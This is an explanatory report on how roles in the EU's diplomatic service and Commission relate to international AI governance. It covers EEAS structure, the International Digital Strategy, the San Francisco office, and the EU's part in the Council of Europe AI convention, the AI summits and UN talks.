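# EU diplomatic service roles as a route into international AI governance

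## The EU's diplomatic service and who speaks for the EU on AI

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the European Union's diplomatic service, began work in 2011 and is based in Brussels. It runs the EU delegations, the equivalent of embassies, in individual countries and at international organisations such as the United Nations. The High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy heads the service. Kaja Kallas, a former prime minister of Estonia, has held the post since December 2024. Under Article 18 of the Treaty on European Union, the leaders of the member states, meeting as the European Council, appoint the High Representative by qualified majority, with the agreement of the President of the European Commission.

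The post spans two institutions. Kallas is also a vice-president of the Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws and manages most of its policies. Under Article 27 of the Treaty on European Union, she chairs the Foreign Affairs Council, where the member states' foreign ministers meet regularly.

At the end of 2025 the EEAS had 5,567 people, according to its *Human Resources Report 2025*. Of these, 2,648 (47.6%) worked in Brussels and 2,919 (52.4%) in the network of 145 delegations and offices, which includes an office in San Francisco. Local agents, whom delegations hire in the host country, make up 63% of EEAS staff abroad and permanent EU officials 17%, so the number of diplomats abroad is much smaller than 2,919. The delegations also house 3,136 Commission staff, slightly more than the EEAS has in the network.

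In Brussels, five of the service's managing directorates cover regions of the world, and a sixth covers multilateral relations, human rights and democracy. Separate deputy secretaries-general oversee geoeconomics and defence. None of these top-level units has technology in its title.

### The rule that divides the work

The staffing is mixed because the EU's delegations belonged to the Commission alone until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009. Merket (2014), in *From Commission to Union Delegations*, describes the change as a major break that gave the EU "quasi-embassies" representing the whole range of its powers. The delegations became shared, but different bodies still held the powers they represented.

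Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the Commission represents the EU abroad, except in the Common Foreign and Security Policy and in a few other cases that the treaties name. This division of roles shapes most of what an EU diplomat can do on AI. Article 24 of the same treaty extends the Common Foreign and Security Policy to all areas of foreign policy and all questions of the Union's security, but it rules out legislation in this field and requires the member states to decide unanimously in most cases. The High Representative and the member states carry out these decisions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is single-market legislation, so the Commission represents the EU in international talks on the matters the Act regulates.

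EU delegations represent the Union as a whole and answer to the High Representative under Article 221 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An EEAS diplomat posted to a delegation may therefore speak for the EU at a meeting on civilian AI, even though the Commission leads on the policy.

For formal agreements, Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lays down a procedure:

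1. The Commission recommends that the EU open negotiations. The High Representative does so instead if the agreement relates "exclusively or principally" to the Common Foreign and Security Policy.
2. The Council, in which the member states' ministers sit, decides whether to authorise the talks. Depending on the subject, it names the negotiator or the head of the negotiating team.
3. The Council adopts negotiating directives, and at the end it authorises the signature and concludes the agreement.

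The Commission therefore represents the EU on civilian AI treaties, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The High Representative and the EEAS represent it on arms control, including the talks on autonomous weapons, alongside member states that take part in their own right.

The word "principally" matters for agreements that combine security with other subjects. A treaty mainly about commercial AI models, with a chapter on their military misuse, would still begin with a Commission recommendation under this test. The EEAS would lead only if security were the main subject. Hoffmeister (2017) describes the result as a multi-layered system of representation. The Commission has a strong role in important areas, while elsewhere the High Representative acts more like an agent of the Council. Most AI policy falls within the areas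 where the Commission has a strong role.

### Who does what on AI

The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) and takes part in international work on AI. The Commission also deals directly with regulators in other countries and is building networks with them on AI. Someone interested in the technical safety of advanced models will probably find more relevant work in the Commission than in the diplomatic service.

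The Council does more than authorise treaties. Foreign ministers develop the EU's external action from guidelines that the European Council sets, but other groups of ministers also deal with AI. The General Affairs Council approved the most recent conclusions on international digital policy, and telecoms ministers heard the latest progress report. An EEAS official working on AI has to follow all of these groups.

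National foreign ministries also run their own AI diplomacy. Article 32 of the Treaty on European Union requires each member state to consult the others before taking any international action that could affect the Union's interests, but governments can still send their own delegates to summits and UN talks. Much of an EU diplomat's work is finding a position that 27 governments will accept.

In June 2026 the Commission named Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence. He advises Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on data centres, chips, large language models and the use of AI in European industry, and must write a report with recommendations. The tasks listed in the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy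 for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* do not include talks with other governments, although his title sounds diplomatic. He is an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027. The Commission said it chose him for expertise that its own staff did not have to the same extent.

The EEAS created its own envoy post in 2025, but for critical raw materials. The AI post went to someone from business rather than a career official from the EEAS or the Commission.

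It also brought a dispute over ethics. The Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest and found none, and that Snabe would suspend his seats on the board of the software company C3.ai and the advisory board of Google Cloud. Four campaign groups objected to his other positions, including the Siemens chairmanship and a board seat at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), written for Transparency International EU, one of the complainants. The case, which the Ombudsman has published as *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns transparency as well as conflicts of interest.

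### How digital policy became diplomacy

The EU's diplomats first dealt with technology as a security issue. In 2017 the EU developed a "cyber diplomacy toolbox", a set of joint responses to cyber attacks. The Digital Compass of March 2021, a plan for the EU's digital development to 2030, added wider geopolitical aims. *Digital diplomacy and the EU's quest for digital geopolitical relevance*, from the think tank ECDPM, describes how the Commission's department for international partnerships, which handles development aid, then built a digital team from scratch in about two years.

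In July 2022 the Council approved its first conclusions on digital diplomacy, which called for it to become a core component of EU external action, according to Science Diplomacy, a website on science in foreign policy. Member states use Council conclusions to tell the EEAS and the Commission what they want, but the conclusions are not legally binding. A second set followed on 26 June 2023, with a list of priority actions. The foreign ministers asked for closer coordination in international bodies, more partnerships on emerging technologies and better use of the EU's and member states' existing digital staff. They also wanted an approach to technology based on human rights, particularly in AI, according to Agence Europe's *Digital diplomacy, EU countries determined to advance a human-centric approach to technology*.

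In April 2024 the European Council invited the Commission and the High Representative to prepare a joint paper on the EU's role in global digital affairs. That paper became the International Digital Strategy of June 2025. The EEAS's *Digital Diplomacy for a secure and competitive Europe* (2025) traces the steps from the invitation to the strategy.

### What the International Digital Strategy contains on AI

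The European Commission's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025), which the High Representative co-signed, aims to make the EU's technology sector more competitive, improve security for the EU and its partners, and shape global digital rules. AI appears under all three aims.

The EU is to attract investment and link partner countries to its AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers for AI. It also offers partners access to AI models for projects in fields such as health care, agriculture and climate. On governance, it makes a broad commitment to work with trusted partners towards a "global level playing field for trustworthy AI" and to promote good governance of AI worldwide. The passage on AI contains nothing specific about the risks of the most capable models. This omission matters for readers who hope to work on those risks,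 because this document sets the agenda for EU digital diplomacy.

The third strand concerns foreign and defence policy. The EU is to work with member states to identify where AI can support the Common Foreign and Security Policy and its branch for military and civilian missions, the Common Security and Defence Policy. This task falls within the EEAS's field, as do related ones such as promoting responsible state behaviour in cyberspace at the UN and publicly attributing cyber attacks to those behind them. But the strategy mostly assigns work to "the EU" without specifying which institution will do it.

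Delegations do more practical work, helping to deliver the "Tech Business Offer", a package of European connectivity, AI, software and public digital systems for partner countries. In Brazil, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, they coordinate with member states' embassies through "Informal Digital Hubs". Much of this work is closer to trade promotion than to negotiating rules for AI.

Outside analysts noticed the same shift. Digital Watch's *Europe's new digital diplomacy*, which draws on the digital diplomacy scholar Jovan Kurbalija, presents the strategy as a turn from values towards security and competitiveness. According to an analysis on the trade platform eTrade for all, spreading EU regulation abroad (the "Brussels effect") has become less prominent, and many questions about implementation remain open. EUISS, the EU's own institute for security studies, was more positive and welcomed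 a coherent framework for scattered initiatives.

### What has happened since

The Council of the EU backed the strategy on 20 November 2025. Its *Council Conclusions on Advancing the International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) ask the Commission and the High Representative to lead the development of global standards for secure and trustworthy AI, among other technologies. Ministers also insisted on "timely and substantive involvement" of the member states in digital partnerships, which shows that national governments do not want to leave this field to the EU institutions.

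In June 2026 the Commission reported to telecoms ministers on the strategy's first year, in the Council of the EU's *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026). Most of the progress is in relations with individual countries. The EU held ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and, for the first time, Canada, on subjects including AI research and AI governance. It also opened digital dialogues with Kenya and Morocco, both covering AI. North Macedonia, Serbia and Moldova are due to host "antennas" of the AI Factories, and a new supercomputing network for AI connects seven centres in the EU with seven in Latin America and the Caribbean.

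Other plans have moved more slowly. The proposed network of digital partners was still in preparation, with talks to begin at technical level. The Informal Digital Hubs were in the same five countries as a year before, though the Commission mentioned a possible extension. The Commission judged the strategy to be "on track", but it based this mostly on meetings held, agreements signed and projects launched, which are weak evidence of whether EU diplomacy has changed how other countries govern AI.

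The Commission wrote little about global AI governance in this account. It reported that the EU had been "engaging openly and constructively" in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that grew out of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's framework for digital cooperation. It mentioned no EU proposal or result from those talks. It was more specific about a UN review of internet policy, crediting the EU with a leading role in reaching an agreed text.

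The EU has agreed defence partnerships with Canada, India, Iceland, Ghana and Australia since June 2025, and such partnerships increasingly cover AI. The Commission's account to telecoms ministers does not cover where AI could support foreign and defence policy, although they would not be the obvious audience for that. In its conclusions of November 2025, the Council had separately tasked the High Representative with bringing emerging technologies regularly before the Political and Security Committee, where member states' ambassadors prepare foreign policy decisions, and with putting them before the foreign ministers by November 2026.

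## The jobs in Brussels, in delegations and in San Francisco

The EEAS has no AI division at its headquarters. Going by its *HQ Organisation chart* of 1 August 2026, five divisions have remits that relate to AI, and they answer to three deputy secretaries-general. Their officials deal with AI alongside other work, such as infrastructure projects, cyber attacks or arms exports.

### The divisions in Brussels

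The Connectivity and Digital Transition division is the closest the EEAS has to a digital policy desk. It belongs to the Global Issues directorate, which also has divisions for migration, the green transition, and economic issues and global health. "Connectivity" includes physical infrastructure, and the EEAS's *Vacancy Notice 2025/173* (2025) advertised a policy officer job in the division on Global Gateway, the EU's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Someone who joins to work on AI rules may therefore spend much of the week on cables and data centres in partner countries.

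Hybrid Threats and Cyber is a security division that works on the EU's diplomatic responses to "hybrid threats", which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage or cyber attacks on hospitals and power grids. It also has a sector for cooperation with other countries, and the EEAS's *Vacancy Notice 2025/191* (2025) advertised the job of heading that sector. AI matters to the division mainly because attackers and defenders both use it.

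The EEAS's division for Disarmament, Non-Proliferation and Arms Export Control handles its work on autonomous weapons. The division's head, Stephan Klement, is also the EU's Special Envoy for Non-Proliferation. The work on autonomous weapons is the clearest case of AI diplomacy that the EEAS leads itself, but the division is small and also covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The EEAS relies heavily on seconded national experts for specialised knowledge of security and defence. Member states lend it these experts and continue to pay their salaries. It had 585 of them at the end of 2025, including 266 from the military. A government specialist in cyber security or weapons technology can therefore move into this work without first becoming a diplomat.

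Multilateral Relations, which follows the UN, is in the same directorate as the human rights and democracy divisions. It is a natural place to work on the UN's civilian AI talks, although the Commission leads on much of their content.

The fifth division counters foreign information manipulation, meaning organised attempts by other states to deceive the public, sometimes with AI-generated text, images or video. It runs public projects such as EUvsDisinfo, a website about pro-Kremlin disinformation. According to an EEAS vacancy notice for a job starting in October 2026, it also works with EU delegations, NATO, the G7 and civil society organisations. The work suits people interested in the misuse of AI more than those interested in how companies build it.

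The August chart lists eleven special envoys, whose subjects include space, energy diplomacy, the Arctic, critical raw materials and small island states. None covers AI, digital policy or cyber security. The EU does have a Senior Envoy for Digital to the United States, who works in San Francisco, and an envoy for industrial AI, who works for the Commission.

The EEAS has tried to recruit at least one senior AI specialist for Brussels. Its job notice *Adviser for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2024) offered a post at grade AD13 or AD14. The AD grades for policy officers, diplomats and managers run from AD5 to AD16, so this was a job for someone late in their career. The 2026 chart does not show the post, but it generally leaves out advisers.

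### Work in the delegations

Few EEAS diplomats abroad can specialise in technology. The EEAS had 1,045 staff in AD posts at the end of 2025, and 59.1% of them worked in Brussels. That leaves about 430 for 145 delegations and offices, or roughly three each, including the ambassador. In a small delegation, a political officer may cover AI along with elections, human rights and other issues.

Digital specialists are more likely to work for the Commission, which sends its own staff to the delegations to handle trade, development aid and most digital policy. Under the Council's 2010 decision on the EEAS, the head of delegation has authority over all the delegation's staff, but the Commission can also send instructions in its own policy areas. A digital counsellor (a fairly senior diplomat) or attaché (a more junior one) may therefore answer to both the head of delegation and a policy department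 in Brussels.

The Washington delegation shows what such work involves. The EEAS's *Policy Officer (Digital Transformation) in the Trade Section* describes a job on a two-year renewable contract with these tasks, among others:

- promoting the EU's digital agenda and looking for areas where the EU and the US could cooperate
- representing the EU at some meetings and conferences, and supporting visiting officials
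- giving presentations on EU digital policy
- supporting DG CNECT, and the AI Office in particular, in their supervisory work
- writing joint reports with the San Francisco office, including on AI policy.

A useful report on a new American AI bill would explain who supports it, how likely it is to pass and where it differs from the AI Act. The diplomat also has to explain EU law to local officials and companies who may have heard only that it is burdensome. In countries that hold a formal digital dialogue with the EU, delegation staff help prepare the agenda and find out in advance what the other government will accept.

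The delegation hires local staff to do some of this work. The EEAS's *Policy Assistant (Digital Transformation) in the Trade and Agriculture Section* offered a local agent's post in a small digital team in Washington. Local agents do not rotate between countries as diplomats do, so they often know the host country's politics better than their managers. The job can be a good way to learn the field, but it is not the first step in a diplomatic career.

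A reorganisation of the network will also affect where specialists can work. In May 2025 a group of commissioners agreed to keep all 145 delegations and offices but divide them into three types. The ten smallest, in countries such as Eritrea, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, will have no Commission staff, according to the EEAS. Each will have an ambassador, one official for both politics and administration, and four locally hired employees, which leaves no room for a digital attaché. Six "reinforced" delegations, including those in Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, will host experts who serve a whole region, with a stronger focus on areas such as Global Gateway. Most of the others will keep a full range of functions.

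At the EU's delegations to the UN in New York and Geneva, diplomats spend much of their time with the EU member states' own missions, agreeing on what the EU will say before a meeting begins. A delegation to a single country deals mostly with that country's government, companies and public. The 27 member states each have a vote in the UN General Assembly, while the EU is an observer whose diplomats can speak and make proposals but not vote.

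Jobs in New York involve General Assembly resolutions and broad political negotiations. Geneva has more technical bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, as well as arms-control talks. Both cities suit people who enjoy negotiating the wording of texts with dozens of governments. Someone who wants regular contact with AI developers would do better in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco office

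The EU opened its San Francisco office on 1 September 2022, after a commitment at the 2021 EU-US summit to cooperate more closely on technology. According to the EEAS's *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022), the office was placed under the authority of the Washington delegation. Its job was to promote EU standards and digital rules and to support the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy. The office started out in the Irish consulate and now has its own premises in the city centre.

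The San Francisco office is small. *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech* (Wanat, 2023) described a team of five. A later EEAS job notice, *Office Support Agent (San Francisco office of the Delegation)*, lists seven, including the support agent. The office therefore has only a few policy jobs, and an applicant may wait years for a suitable one.

Gerard de Graaf, its first head, described the work in an early interview for EU Cyber Direct's *From Westphalia to San Francisco*. Part of the job is to explain EU law to people on the West Coast, who in his experience think more about the Pacific than about Europe. The other part is to tell Brussels what is happening in fields such as AI, chips and quantum computing. California is nine hours behind Brussels, so the working day there starts as the one in Brussels ends.

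The office meets large technology companies one at a time. De Graaf said they did not like to talk in front of competitors, and some were keen to see EU rules applied in full to their rivals. He said the office was also in regular contact with universities, civil society groups and the California legislature in Sacramento. He thought state lawmakers mattered because other states often follow California's lead, and because Congress was unlikely to pass broad technology laws soon.

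De Graaf said the office was "not a sheriff outpost" for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms. Commission departments in Brussels enforce these laws. The Commission's politicians also tend to hold the most senior meetings themselves. During one visit to California, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen planned to meet the chief executives of Apple, Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States for high-level meetings*. Local staff typically help to prepare such visits and follow up on them, and the office lists connecting visitors with people in the Bay Area among its tasks.

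#### Events on AI and other subjects

The office's most visible activity is "Brussels to the Bay", a series of public discussions. The first session listed in the EEAS's archive of past events, *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024), was held in April 2023 and covered AI governance. Sessions on the AI Act and international AI safety followed, and in March 2024 the office held an information session about the new AI Office in Brussels.

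The session closest to frontier AI governance featured Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired work on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a vice-chair. Lauro Langosco, a technology specialist from the AI Office, gave a presentation, and Isabel Hahn, the San Francisco office's policy officer, moderated. According to the EEAS's *Brussels to the Bay*, they discussed the Code's possible effects outside Europe, as well as SB 53, California's law on the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. To moderate an event like this, a policy officer needs to know the subject well enough to question its leading experts in public.

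The programme for 2026 has been broader. The EEAS lists these events on the office's page:

- **16 January:** a discussion of the Digital Markets Act and competition policy, with speakers from the Commission, the review site Yelp and the technology blog Techdirt.
- **25 March:** a session on cyber security with speakers from the Commission, Europol and US policy circles, which also dealt with AI and quantum technologies.
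- **15 April:** a conversation with Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, about simpler rules for companies and how EU data protection law applies to AI.
- **8–12 May:** Europe Day celebrations, with a flag-raising at City Hall and a reception.
- **26–28 May:** a visit by Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, who met technology executives and spoke with about 100 Europeans working in the area.

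AI came up at several of these events, but none had AI governance as its main subject. At the Metsola event, many participants complained that it is hard to raise money in Europe and that its market is fragmented. A diplomat in this office needs to be as comfortable with start-up finance as with AI safety.

#### Who gets the senior jobs

De Graaf opened the Metsola discussion in May 2026 as head of the office, and the EEAS lists him in that role on the office's web page. He had spent more than 30 years in the Commission. Immediately before San Francisco, he was a director in DG CNECT, responsible for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. He worked in Washington as a trade counsellor from 1997 to 2001, according to the World Economic Forum's *Gerard de Graaf*.

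His deputy, Joanna Smolinska, has a similar background. She had worked for the Commission for nearly 15 years, the last six in DG CNECT, and helped develop the same two laws. She has been deputy head since the office opened.

Two careers are a small sample, but they fit the rest of the evidence about digital posts. For a senior job in San Francisco, years of work on EU technology law appear to count for more than years in embassies. DG CNECT is therefore worth serious consideration for someone who wants to work in this office, even though the office is part of the diplomatic network. An EEAS career offers a better chance of becoming an ambassador or working on security, but a less certain route to San Francisco.

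### Influence and the dispute with Washington

It is hard to tell how much difference the San Francisco office has made. The EEAS mostly publishes accounts of events and visits, which show that the office can bring important people together but not that a company or a legislature acted differently as a result. SB 53, for example, covers some of the same ground as the EU's Code of Practice, but the session with Bengio took place after California's governor had signed it. De Graaf was describing his own office's success when he said in his early interview that there was great respect in Sacramento for the EU's work, and that some Americans hoped Europe would solve problems their own politicians could not.

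De Graaf called the office a pilot and mentioned India and China as places where the EU might try something similar. Member states have been experimenting too. In *The rise of the tech envoy*, Bicchi notes "apparent confusion in the field", with some governments keeping a technology ambassador at home and others giving the job to their consul general in San Francisco. The EU's office therefore shares the city with national diplomats who do similar work, and these national posts are also worth considering for applicants.

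Politics has made the job harder. When the office opened, its head, De Graaf, could point to broad agreement with the Biden administration, and he called the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles, a "carbon copy" of the AI Act. But some politicians in Washington were already accusing the EU of targeting American companies. He replied that the rules applied only to business in the EU's single market, and that European and Chinese companies had to comply too.

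By 2026 the EU and the US were quarrelling about much more than technology. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland early that year as a turning point for European officials. He argues that the two sides still share many aims, such as protecting children online and limiting Google's power over apps, but that politicians cannot easily admit it. He therefore considers cooperation a "non-starter" for now, even where both would benefit. Scott ran workshops on the subject for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, so he has heard from officials in private as well as in public.

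Virkkunen has been more optimistic. In September 2026 she played down the gap between EU and US regulation, pointing to American courts' role in policing technology companies, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). One of Scott's own examples gives her view some support, since a California settlement over Meta's social media services resembles the Commission's findings against the company.

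This probably makes contacts with states, universities and companies more valuable to the San Francisco office, because those contacts can continue when talks with the federal government stall. But the office answers to the delegation in Washington and cannot ignore the wider dispute. Its staff have to defend laws that the US president attacks while keeping good relations with companies those laws regulate. People who would find this frustrating may want to think carefully before applying.

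### What a vacancy notice reveals

The European Commission's *Job Description Form* (2024) describes the most relevant job for someone interested in advanced AI, an AI policy officer in San Francisco who works under the head of the office. The officer helps DG CNECT, and especially the AI Office, oversee AI companies. The tasks include monitoring developments that affect whether providers and users of generative AI comply with EU rules. The job is therefore closer to regulation than de Graaf's remark about the sheriff might suggest, although Brussels still decides on enforcement.

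The post is for a contract agent, someone an EU institution employs outside the permanent civil service. It is in function group IV, the highest of four, which covers policy work. The job belongs to DG CNECT, so a person could do some of the most specialised AI work in the EU's diplomatic network without ever working for the EEAS.

Under EU staff rules, candidates for this group normally need a university degree that took at least three years, a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The rules set no minimum amount of experience for the group as a whole, but individual vacancies can, and experience affects the starting grade. For this job, knowledge of the AI Act and the ability to follow technical developments would help.

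Other digital, cyber and AI posts come with quite different terms:

| Post | Place | Contract or grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy officer | San Francisco | Contract agent, function group IV |
| Digital policy officer | Washington | Two-year renewable contract |
| Digital policy assistant | Washington | Local agent, group II |
| Policy officer, connectivity and digital transition | Brussels | AD5–AD12 for EU officials; AD7 for member-state candidates |
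| Head of sector, international cyber cooperation | Brussels | AD5–AD12 for EU officials; AD7 for member-state candidates |
| Policy officer, information manipulation | Brussels | Contract agent, function group IV |
| Adviser for AI and emerging technologies | Brussels | AD13–AD14 for EU officials; AD13 for member-state candidates |

An EU official who takes the policy officer's post in Brussels can keep a grade as high as AD12, while a national diplomat starts at AD7 even after a long career at home. Despite the title, the head of sector for cyber cooperation has the same grade range as an ordinary policy officer, and the EEAS does not count heads of sector as managers.

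## What EU diplomats do in AI treaties, summits and UN talks

The EU's best-documented AI negotiation was over the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the EU ratified in May 2026. Commission officials did nearly all the publicly recorded work on it. EEAS diplomats do more at the UN, especially in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### The Framework Convention, step by step

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. In 2022 it set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft a binding treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members joined the talks.

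In August 2022 the Commission asked the Council of the EU for a mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe convention. Under its draft, the Commission would consult a special committee of the Council of the EU during the talks, according to EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022). Global Partners Digital (2022), a digital rights group, reported that the Commission still had no mandate when the negotiators met in September and unexpectedly asked them for more time. Groups including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials objected in an appeal on the website of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, urging the EU to consider the consequences of a delay.

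The Council of the European Union authorised the negotiations on 21 November 2022 in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), seven months after the committee began meeting. Other governments could send negotiators with instructions from one capital, but the EU first had to settle who would speak for it.

At the February 2023 round, according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed* (2023), the Commission argued for effective supervision of the treaty through regular consultations among the parties and supervisory authorities in each of them. It also wanted the treaty to be consistent with the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. The EEAS's *EU participates actively in Council of Europe negotiations* (2023) described the goal as a flexible convention that did not overlap with other treaties. To keep the treaty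 consistent with the AI Act, a negotiator in Strasbourg had to know the law's latest draft, which favoured the officials working on it in Brussels.

#### Who was in the room

The attendance lists fit this explanation. For the January 2024 round, the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) has a heading for the EU's Strasbourg delegation with no names under it. Eight people from the Commission attended: four from DG CNECT (one a legal trainee), two from the justice department and two from the legal service. The Council of Europe's (2024) list for the final round that March also has no names under the delegation's heading. The EU's data protection supervisor and its Fundamental Rights Agency sent staff to both rounds.

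When the committee met in November 2025, after the treaty was finished, the Council of Europe listed four officials from the AI Office and three from the data protection supervisor as representing the EU, and again nobody from the delegation. The committee's mandate ended that year. A Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies has replaced it, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

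The heading is empty, so these lists don't show that any diplomat from the Strasbourg delegation attended the talks. The delegation may still have done some work on them, since the EEAS reported on the talks in public and delegations normally keep in touch with other countries' missions between rounds.

National diplomats were more likely to take part. In January 2024, Germany sent the head of its foreign ministry's AI coordination division, Lithuania sent a second secretary from its foreign ministry, and Spain's team included the deputy to its ambassador in Strasbourg. Many other governments chose lawyers from their justice or digital ministries, and Belgium's team included a law professor. The name of a legal adviser on the 2024 Dutch list also appears in the November 2025 list, as an AI Office policy officer.

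#### From signature to ratification

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of member states' foreign ministers, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. In August, the Council of the EU approved the EU's signature. Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, signed for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September, as Eunews reported.

The EU then had to "conclude" the treaty, which means agreeing to be bound by it. The Commission proposed this on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council of the EU adopted its decision on 21 April. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe, 2026).

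Kaja Kallas signed the April decision as chair of the ministers' meeting that adopted it. Any formation of the Council can approve a text that officials have already agreed, so her signature is not evidence that the EEAS led the work on the decision.

### Why the EU treated a human rights treaty as market law

Although the Framework Convention is about human rights and democracy, the Commission based the EU's membership on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the legal basis depends on what an agreement mainly aims at and contains, and that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, whose main basis is Article 114. The two texts also share a definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD.

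The choice allowed the Council to decide by qualified majority, with the Parliament's consent, instead of unanimously. It also meant that only the EU had the power to join the treaty, because the treaty could affect common EU rules. The member states are not parties in their own right.

The EU will apply the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Ratification therefore does not create a second AI law, and companies that already comply with EU law should notice little change. The Commission monitors how the EU carries out the treaty.

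#### The diplomacy still to come

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments. The EU is a single party but wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. It has to negotiate this as part of the rules of procedure. The parties must adopt those rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so any other party could block the EU's request.

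If the EU gets the voting rights, the Commission will cast the votes. Each member state may send one representative to accompany the Commission's team, and the Council expects to help form every position. If the EU does not get the voting rights, the Commission is to propose that member states join the treaty alongside it. The Council told the Commission not to discuss national security at these meetings, since that remains each government's responsibility.

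To avoid setting a precedent, the member states provided in their decision for a new assessment of who holds which powers for each further international agreement on AI. A future treaty on the most capable models might therefore give national governments, and perhaps the EEAS, a larger role than this one did.

### Whether the treaty is in force, and whether it is strong enough

The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. The treaty cannot take effect before February 2027 and will probably take effect later.

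The EU's legal choice makes the threshold harder to reach. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from members. Its member states do belong to the Council of Europe but are not joining the treaty themselves, which leaves 19 countries that could supply the three. Fifteen of them have signed.

Critics have mostly said the treaty is too weak. When negotiators met for the last time in March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor was concerned that the draft might not provide a strong and effective legal framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS Statement regarding Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The final text binds public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate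 measures". The treaty does not cover national security, defence or most research on systems not yet in use.

The Commission answers that the treaty sets a common minimum, which each party may exceed, and that it can reach countries the AI Act cannot. The EU has also formally declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to private companies. Norway made a similar declaration, while Ukraine chose other measures.

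This works well for Europe, where the AI Act covers companies anyway. It works much less well for the United States, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and could choose the looser option if it ratified. The treaty spreads some of the AI Act's principles but not its detailed duties or its enforcement, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote when the EU signed that the Act "goes global".

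### The AI summits

The international AI summits produce political declarations, which are quicker to agree than treaties because nobody has to ratify them. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Von der Leyen represented the EU, which joined 28 countries, including the United States and China, in signing the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. She also took part in the virtual leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration.

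At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. The EU signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the EU endorsed a declaration that focused more on access to AI and its economic benefits than on extreme risks. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

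The Commission may have to work with the member states even on a text without legal force. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's signature of a non-binding document with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. National governments also attend the summits and sign for themselves, so the Commission has good reason to consult them early.

There is no documented EEAS role in drafting the four summit texts. The EU delegations in London, Seoul and New Delhi probably helped with preparations and reported on what the host government wanted. The EU had no embassy in Paris to do this, because it does not keep delegations to its own member states. The technical follow-up went to the AI Office, which represents the EU in the international network of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. The AI Office and host governments are better places to start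 than the EEAS for someone who wants to work on the substance of these meetings.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

EU delegations do more of the daily work at the UN. Before a negotiation, diplomats from the 27 member states meet at the EU delegation and go through a draft position line by line, often with instructions from their capitals, until nobody objects. An EU diplomat then reads out the result on behalf of the EU and its member states, and candidate countries often add their names. If the 27 cannot agree, the EU stays silent or says something vaguer, and governments speak for themselves.

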